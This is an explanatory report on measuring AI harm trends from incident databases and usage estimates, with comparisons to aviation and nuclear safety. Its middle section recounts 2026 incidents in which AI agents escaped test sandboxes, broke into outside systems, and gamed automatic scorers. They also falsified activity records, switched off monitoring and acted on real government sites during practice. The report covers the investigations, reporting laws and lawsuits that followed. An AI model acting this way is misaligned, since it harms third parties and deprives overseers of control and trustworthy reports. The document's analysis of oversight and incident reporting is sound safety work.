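To see how often AI harms people in everyday use, which tests of safeguards don't show, most people look at the AI Incident Database, the public catalogue that McGregor founded. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that automatically gathers AI incidents from the news, and its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

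These numbers look like the software record. But, as with news reports about driverless cars, the count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of incidents recorded

Assuming the same share of incidents is recorded, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean that incidents per use had roughly halved if AI use tripled, or risen 55% if use stayed level. Outside driverless cars, the amount of use usually has to be estimated, and two studies from 2026 provide figures.

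### How incidents get into the databases

The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms", so a near miss counts the same as a death. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a case must pass. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and get it to someone who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident.

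The losses at each filter multiply, so if half of all cases got through each of the six filters, only one in 64 would reach the database. If the share passing just one filter then rose from 50% to 75%, the number of recorded incidents would rise by half with no change in the harm. The database will probably include a chatbot that says something shocking to an American user but miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

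Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The count also depends on the editors' own research. They added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July. But about 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton saw reports of faked videos around an election there and worked back through the local press. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

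The total also combines different kinds of incidents. In an earlier count from the database, which TechRound put at 346 incidents for 2025, deepfakes were the largest group. Booth reports that entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those about malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. A language model sorted the entries into these categories, and researchers have not fully validated the results.

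The OECD monitor is bigger but counts some events many times. It groups articles from a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can be counted as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three were left after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

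### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their approach from epidemiology. They first define a narrow question, stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods and put the result in one of four classes:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
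| Exposure shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too poor to show either trend, they call the question unclassifiable.

The classes help identify what needs urgent attention, but they can't show whether to forecast from the record of software or aviation. When use is growing, "mitigating" covers every b above zero, so the label can apply whether the harm count is rising or falling.

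The incident rate also depends on what counts as one use. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which could divide injuries by the number of AI outputs, clinician decisions made in response to an output, or patient encounters involving AI. Suppose ten patients are injured in 1,000 stays, and the AI produces 200 outputs per stay. The rate is 1% per stay or 0.005% per output. If new software doubles the number of outputs and ten patients are still injured, the rate per output halves, although the patients are no safer.

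### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which American users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage either.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
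| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

Each conversation became much safer while the total harm grew, so the class is "mitigating".

Nobody publishes these totals, so the researchers estimated them from proxies. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed 18% were American. They then scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. That gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to the whole period gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.

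In this estimate, exposure therefore grows only with the number of users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew faster than estimated.

The harmful share comes from OpenAI's tests of successive models. The study assumes it was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. OpenAI ran these tests on "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate the harmful share in ordinary ones, and the millions in the table aren't reliable counts. The ratio between the years is more reliable, provided the tests overstate the share by about the same factor in both.

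A bigger worry is that the study assumes every other company's chatbot improved as much as OpenAI's. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If the other chatbots had kept giving harmful responses 60% of the time, the overall rate would have fallen by only about a quarter, instead of almost half.

The yearly totals also hide how suddenly the count changed. On the study's assumptions, harmful conversations rose to more than 600,000 in July 2025 and dropped to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024, when there were a seventh as many users. The count was therefore falling steeply by the end of 2025, even though the yearly totals show a rise. If the harmful share stayed at 8%, exposure would have to reach 50 million conversations a year to produce 4 million harmful ones again. The fall looks more like the drop in hijackings after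 the new rules of 1973 than like a smooth learning curve.

To account for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulate many combinations. The resulting weights are 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations disagree about the direction of a trend, so these weights aren't plain probabilities. Before that adjustment, the harm rate falls in about 82% of simulations, rises in about 14% and stays roughly flat in the rest.

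Most of the harmful conversations presumably led to no injury. The researchers found two individual cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and six for 2025. But their automated count for 2025 was at least 10,014, because the language model doing the counting took large numbers from a few general entries, one of them about OpenAI's own statistics. The study leaves out any harm that chatbots prevented, for example by persuading someone to call a helpline.

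### Why attacks couldn't be classified

The same method failed for crimes that use AI. Mengesha and colleagues used yearly breach reports from the telecoms company Verizon to study cyberattacks on large financial companies. Recorded breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in who sent Verizon data. No source gives the number of breaches that involved AI, and nobody knows how many attacks were attempted, because attackers don't report the ones that fail.

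Deepfake investment scams were no easier to judge. Americans made about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but the FBI's reports had no section on AI until the 2025 edition, which linked about 4,400 of that year's complaints to AI. Whether the rate rose or fell could also depend on the denominator. The share of American adults who use the internet has been stable at 96%, so complaints per potential victim rose by about half. Complaints per attempted scam may well have fallen, because attempts seem to have multiplied. The researchers lean towards thinking the rate fell, but they abstain because they can't quantify the change.

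Adaptive adversaries are the main reason to expect AI safety to follow the record of software, and they also make exposure hard to measure. The self-harm study covers a problem in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so the improvement it reports may be weak evidence about fraud or hacking.

### An index of incidents and usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, each an average of several series set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines:

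- entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's figures for complaints received, moderation actions and reports of child sexual abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and similar reports;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI.

The usage index combines users of Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80% in two years.

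The researchers tested this by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, which had very little data for 2023. With any single series removed, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

Leaving out series shows that no single source drives the result, but it doesn't test whether the series measure harm, and several don't. An account ban may mean Anthropic stopped someone before they did damage. If the company hires more people to look for misuse, bans go up even if harm goes down. A copyright suit by a newspaper counts as much as a suit over a death. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index mixes harms, thwarted attempts and allegations, and call the result directional but not definitive.

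The index may overstate growth in use, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google runs AI on ordinary searches. Growth in business spending understates it, because prices have fallen.

The lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did the analysis and also has an interest in the subject. The report argues for a large market in AI insurance, and a falling incident rate helps that argument by making AI look insurable. But the report also says that insurability is "trending the wrong way" because the worst losses are growing, so it doesn't only present AI as safe. Others can at least rebuild the index, since it is built from public sources.

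### Estimating b for AI

Both studies provide enough data to calculate b. If use grows k-fold and the count grows m-fold, the learning-curve formula gives b = 1 − ln m / ln k. The first and third rows below use the studies' main figures, and the other rows show how much b changes with different choices.

| Comparison | Growth in use | Growth in count | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm conversations, 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
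| Same, if only ChatGPT improved | 3 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Incident and usage indices, 2023–2025 | 19.3 | 3.8 | 0.55 |
| Same, without the AI Incident Database | 19.3 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| Same, without OpenAI's disclosures | 19.3 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.07 |

With b at about 0.55, each doubling of AI use would cut harms per use by about 32% but raise the total number of harms by about 37%. The software base rate predicts the same pattern.

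The figures 0.54 and 0.55 are rough estimates of different things over different periods. One covers a single kind of bad response, and the other covers a mixture of bans, lawsuits and news stories. The two estimates also aren't fully independent, because both use ChatGPT's user numbers and McGregor is an author of both studies. Their agreement is probably mostly luck. On Mengesha and colleagues' own assumptions about error, there is roughly a 15% chance that b was above 1, meaning that total harm fell, and about the same chance that it was below 0, meaning that each conversation became more dangerous.

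These estimates also use each year's exposure rather than the running total, although developers learn from all the use so far. A more elaborate calculation wouldn't help much, because there are only two or three yearly figures and one abrupt improvement in mid-2025.

The speed of improvement may be more informative than b. The harm rate fell by about 45% in a year in the self-harm study and by about 56% a year in the index, compared with about 9% a year for fatal airline accidents in Boeing's last two decades. If these figures are roughly right, AI has been improving much faster than aviation did, and the count has risen only because use grew faster than the harm rate fell. If the rate kept halving every year, the count would fall in any year when use less than doubled. But early improvements may be the easiest, and neither study shows that the pace will last.

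### Severity and unreported failures

Neither study measures how serious the harm was. The self-harm study counts a chatbot's weak attempt to discourage someone the same as active encouragement, and the index gives no extra weight to a death.

Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions. These are selected cases, and courts move slowly, so they can't establish a trend in average severity. In the index, usage grew about five times as much as incidents, so if the average incident had become five times as costly, the cost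 of harm per use would not have fallen.

Failures inside businesses are also largely missing. A company whose AI agent corrupts its customer records has little reason to tell a journalist, and lawyers may advise against even writing it down. McGregor says many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes without the word "incident", but those records stay private.

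A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives a partial view. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents. The share of these organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which Stanford HAI presents as an increase in incidents. But the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%, and the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%, so the average number per affected organisation may have barely changed. Business use of AI grew quickly over the same period, so a steady number of incidents would mean fewer incidents per use. It could also mean that managers don't hear about most failures. Only 18% of the organisations with incidents rated their response as excellent in 2025, down from 28% in 2024.

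## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: reporting, lawsuits and insurance

A company can usually keep an AI failure private, but not when its agents break into somebody else's computers. That happened several times in the summer of 2026, while companies and outside testers were measuring how well new models could hack. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was small. The incidents matter mainly because the response to them gives a good idea of which safeguards that helped make aviation safer also exist for AI: mandatory reporting of failures, independent investigation and regulators who order fixes.

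### What happened

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had put the agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI said they downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that they had also reached five customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

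OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and their recorded reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

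Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. It told the police and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. In late June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and they shut it down. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and agents were online again the next day. People saw these near misses and did too little about them, as happened with the close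 calls before the Washington collision. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Other developers soon found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It later disclosed a fourth. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Meta also disclosed a break-in.

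On 28 July, UK AISI discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations during its own testing. This happened in ten of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they aren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

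These figures work out to about one failure in 12 runs for UK AISI and one in 47,000 for Anthropic's first search. Neither is a usable harm rate, because UK AISI repeated a single challenge with the internet switched on, while Anthropic searched a huge number of runs, most of which probably gave Claude little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

Outsiders learned of the incidents in very different ways. The details below on Google and Australia come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), and those on Philadelphia come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

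| Incident | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught them |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | Anthropic searched old test runs and announced the results |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Google confirmed it nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a public government inbox a month after discovering it |
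| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | Anthropic noticed about two months later, then told the police |

### Who had to report

Airlines must report crashes, but AI companies can mostly choose whether to report incidents, because existing reporting laws set a very high threshold.

California requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On 10 August a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told lawmakers that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

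Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why the law might not require a report. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

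The argument for counting the attack as deception became stronger sixteen days after Snow spoke, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the activity records examined. But the falsified entries were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. It would also be hard to show that the attack raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

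Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours and essentially the same definition. Arnold and Llerena object convincingly that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets such a definition until they have read a report on it. OpenAI's leaders opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, but the company now wants the current law toughened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

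OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office of the incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It's unclear whether this incident qualified, since it injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

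### Who investigated, and with what access

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

The researchers were much less independent than air-crash investigators. OpenAI set the period they could study, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they could say whether it had removed anything important. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. It therefore also excluded the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, which is probably one of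 the first things an air-crash investigator would have asked about. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

Within those limits, they had good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They estimate this covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't run the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers.

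There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, read most of it. They caught it making errors and can't rule out that it lied to them. Air crash investigators don't have this problem, because a flight recorder doesn't alter its own data and isn't used to write the report.

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That was much faster than most air-crash inquiries, partly because the scope was narrow. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. Anthropic has since agreed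 to give METR wider access for eight weeks, which would be closer to a full investigation.

No regulator ordered repairs across the industry, as happens in the last step of an air-crash inquiry. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also told another company about a flaw in that company's software that OpenAI's agents had exploited, so the company's other customers may benefit. But nobody can order Google or Meta to make OpenAI's changes, whereas the FAA can require repairs across the industry with an airworthiness directive.

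### The start of a system, or company goodwill?

In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, described what a better reporting system would need. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, including those in training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent did something, plan their fixes and share what they learned. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Governments would follow up on the fixes and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. GovAI notes that even the EU's rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons.

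The US government adopted part of this in October, when the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. Under these practices, an agent causes a control incident if it does something significant that nobody told it to do and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident in early July, when its agents took over an internal server before they attacked Hugging Face.

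The practices also cover near misses and give companies a channel for reporting them. Under them, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. Prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because an attacker is directing the agent.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further and said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report these break-ins, so it's unclear what would happen to a company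 that ignored the task force.

Hoefer thinks that parts of the US government are building the reporting systems that researchers have wanted for years. As reports accumulate, they could show which failures keep happening and which safeguards catch them. Fischer and Presta stress that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

For now Fischer and Presta's description fits better. Aviation's near-miss reports are voluntary too, but they supplement compulsory accident investigations. AI has started with voluntary reporting, which the Australian and Google cases suggest is unreliable. Outsiders can sometimes force a disclosure, as Hugging Face did, but only if they notice the attack.

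A reporting system built around a few large developers would also miss agents that run on downloaded models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the developer of an open model often can't see what goes wrong when other people use it. They want reporting duties extended to the businesses that build and run agents. They also warn that reports will be unreliable until there are common standards for writing them and analysing incidents.

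### Did the same failures happen again?

Disclosure didn't stop the failures straight away. UK AISI discovered its incident a week after OpenAI's announcement, in a test that still combined internet access with disabled safeguards. Anthropic had further trouble after its own announcement on 30 July. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. This was much less serious than a break-in, but a model had again acted on a real system when it was supposed to be practising.

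Many of the later announcements concern older events, so they don't show that agents were getting worse. OpenAI reported six more incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it reported another four, including two that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

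Anthropic's larger search is more reassuring. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about. A model may overlook or excuse the behaviour of models like itself, which is also a weakness of using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate Hugging Face, but Claude's review did at least find the four known cases.

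Developers and testers could replay an incident with each new model to check more directly whether the failure has been fixed. That would resemble the best evidence from aviation, where new devices reduced the particular accidents they were meant to prevent. The evidence would be weaker, though, because a model may detect that the replay is a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

### Lawsuits

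On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

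The fines could be small. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted each incident as a violation, the total would be about $400,000, roughly the value of the computing that the outside researchers used. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the money, though it would bind only one company.

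The suit may also affect how much companies disclose. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI made only 27 of the 80 or more incidents public. That allegation gives other companies a reason to publish more. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Using a company's report against it gives companies a reason to write less down. The legal protection that GovAI wants would reduce this problem, much as waived penalties do for pilots who report near misses.

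At least eight states are also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Florida sued first (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). None of these suits has reached a judgment, so it's still unclear how far existing law will make AI companies pay. A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

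Criminal law probably won't do much. The main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that it's hard to identify a responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

Civil liability may do more. Polinsky and Shavell expected it to help most in cases like this one, where the victim, Hugging Face, had no part in OpenAI's test and no regulator was checking how OpenAI ran it.

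### Insurance

Insurers could reward careful companies without waiting for the courts, but many don't know how much AI risk they already cover. Trout and colleagues find that most of this coverage is "silent", meaning that it comes from ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. If a company's agent damages a customer's database, the company's liability insurer may have to pay, even though it never asked about agents or charged for covering them.

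Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, which limits their losses but leaves customers without cover. Others have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, though on inconsistent terms. Demand seems strong. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of businesses wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI. But insurers may overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

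The risk is hard to price because insurers normally rely on past claims. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, or increases eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from much less capable agents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test a customer's agents directly and set prices from the results. An insurer could then charge less for a system with better safeguards without waiting for years of accident data.

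They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical investigation before settling a major claim. That would copy part of an air-crash inquiry without a new law, and a shared database could spread the findings. But an insurer can demand this only from its own customers, and a company that prefers secrecy could pay for a small incident itself instead of filing a claim.

Insurers could also face claims from thousands of businesses on the same day if one model is faulty, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of these suppliers for now, so ordinary business policies would put little pressure on the companies whose agents broke out in 2026. For those companies, they suggest a mutual insurer owned and funded by its members, with governments covering the largest losses. Each developer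 would then have to help pay for its competitors' accidents, which would give it a good reason to check how those competitors run their tests.

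## Nuclear core melts: when the first failure is the catastrophe

A core melt happens when a reactor's fuel loses its cooling and gets hot enough to melt, which can release huge amounts of radioactive material. One core melt could cost more than any single operator could pay, so American nuclear operators already share the cost of one another's accidents, much as Trout and colleagues suggest for AI developers. The industry tries never to have a core melt, so it has had very few to learn from.

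A learning curve depends on failures that people survive, usually many of them. People need these failures to find causes and to tell whether the failure rate is falling. If an industry has 100 accidents in one decade and 50 in the next, with the same amount of use, its accident rate has almost certainly fallen. But nobody can be sure after a drop from four accidents to two, because a drop at least that large would happen about a third of the time even if the rate hadn't changed.

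Learning is hardest for a first-of-kind failure, which has no earlier example to reveal its frequency or cause. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) describes how nuclear engineers learned several of their main rules from such failures. After an experimental American reactor went out of control in the 1950s, designers had to ensure that a reactor's reaction slows as its power rises. A 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain led designers to use several barriers against radiation leaks. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to realistic control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. The 2011 Fukushima accident pushed designers towards cooling that works for long periods without mains power or generators.

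### What the experts predicted

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a disastrous accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, replaced the poll with a calculation. Its analysts listed events that could start an accident, worked out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiplied the probabilities. For example, if a leak happens once in 100 years and emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, that route leads to a melt once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the routes gave one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

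A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method in 1978 but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The accident partly restored the study's reputation, because the study had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, still argued that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

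### What happened

The observed rate of core melts depends on what counts as an accident. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts them separately. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, lists further estimates, including those by Kaiser and Cochran below.

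| Who counted | Accidents counted | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 5,000 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4: the same, plus a British reactor in 1967 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues | 5: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 3,000 reactor-years |
| Cochran | 11: the same five, plus six mostly early accidents | 1,300 reactor-years |

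All these rates are at least four times the 1975 prediction, but they are imprecise. Rose and Sweeting's 95% interval, based on only four accidents, runs from one in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

The prediction looks less accurate for the world than for the United States. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts in the 14,766 reactor-years that Rose and Sweeting examined was about 0.74, and the chance of four or more was less than 1%. But the 1975 study was about American reactors, which had one melt in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one melt in that many reactor-years was 17%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the study.

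Recent calculations for American plants put the rate of core damage between four events in a million reactor-years and one in 10,000, with a median close to the 1975 figure. Core damage is a slightly wider category than melting because it includes fuel about to melt. Siu and colleagues trust these calculations more than the world averages, because reactors differ and operators have improved them after accidents. That is a good reason not to apply a world average to a particular plant, but it doesn't show that the calculations are right. A forecaster also wants to know how often such calculations leave something out.

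### Fewer accidents, but a few enormous ones

Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at lesser accidents. The Guardian's list of 16 accidents and incidents at power plants showed no clear improvement. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly risk per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, while total experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years. That gives a b of about 0.18 in the learning-curve formula, so each doubling of experience cut the rate by only about 12%. The lists are incomplete, though. The United States had more than three times as many listed accidents per reactor-year as other countries, and Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether its reactors were worse or its reporting was better.

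Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used an extended version of Sovacool's list, with 174 accidents and a dollar cost for each. Accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at about 0.002–0.003 per reactor-year, or one a year worldwide. The median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million to $77 million after Three Mile Island, though part of that fall may come from better reporting of small accidents.

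The largest accidents did not shrink in the same way. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette describe the costs since 1980 with a power law, the kind of heavy-tailed distribution that Geer suggested for cyber incidents:

chance that an accident costs more than x ∝ x^(−α)

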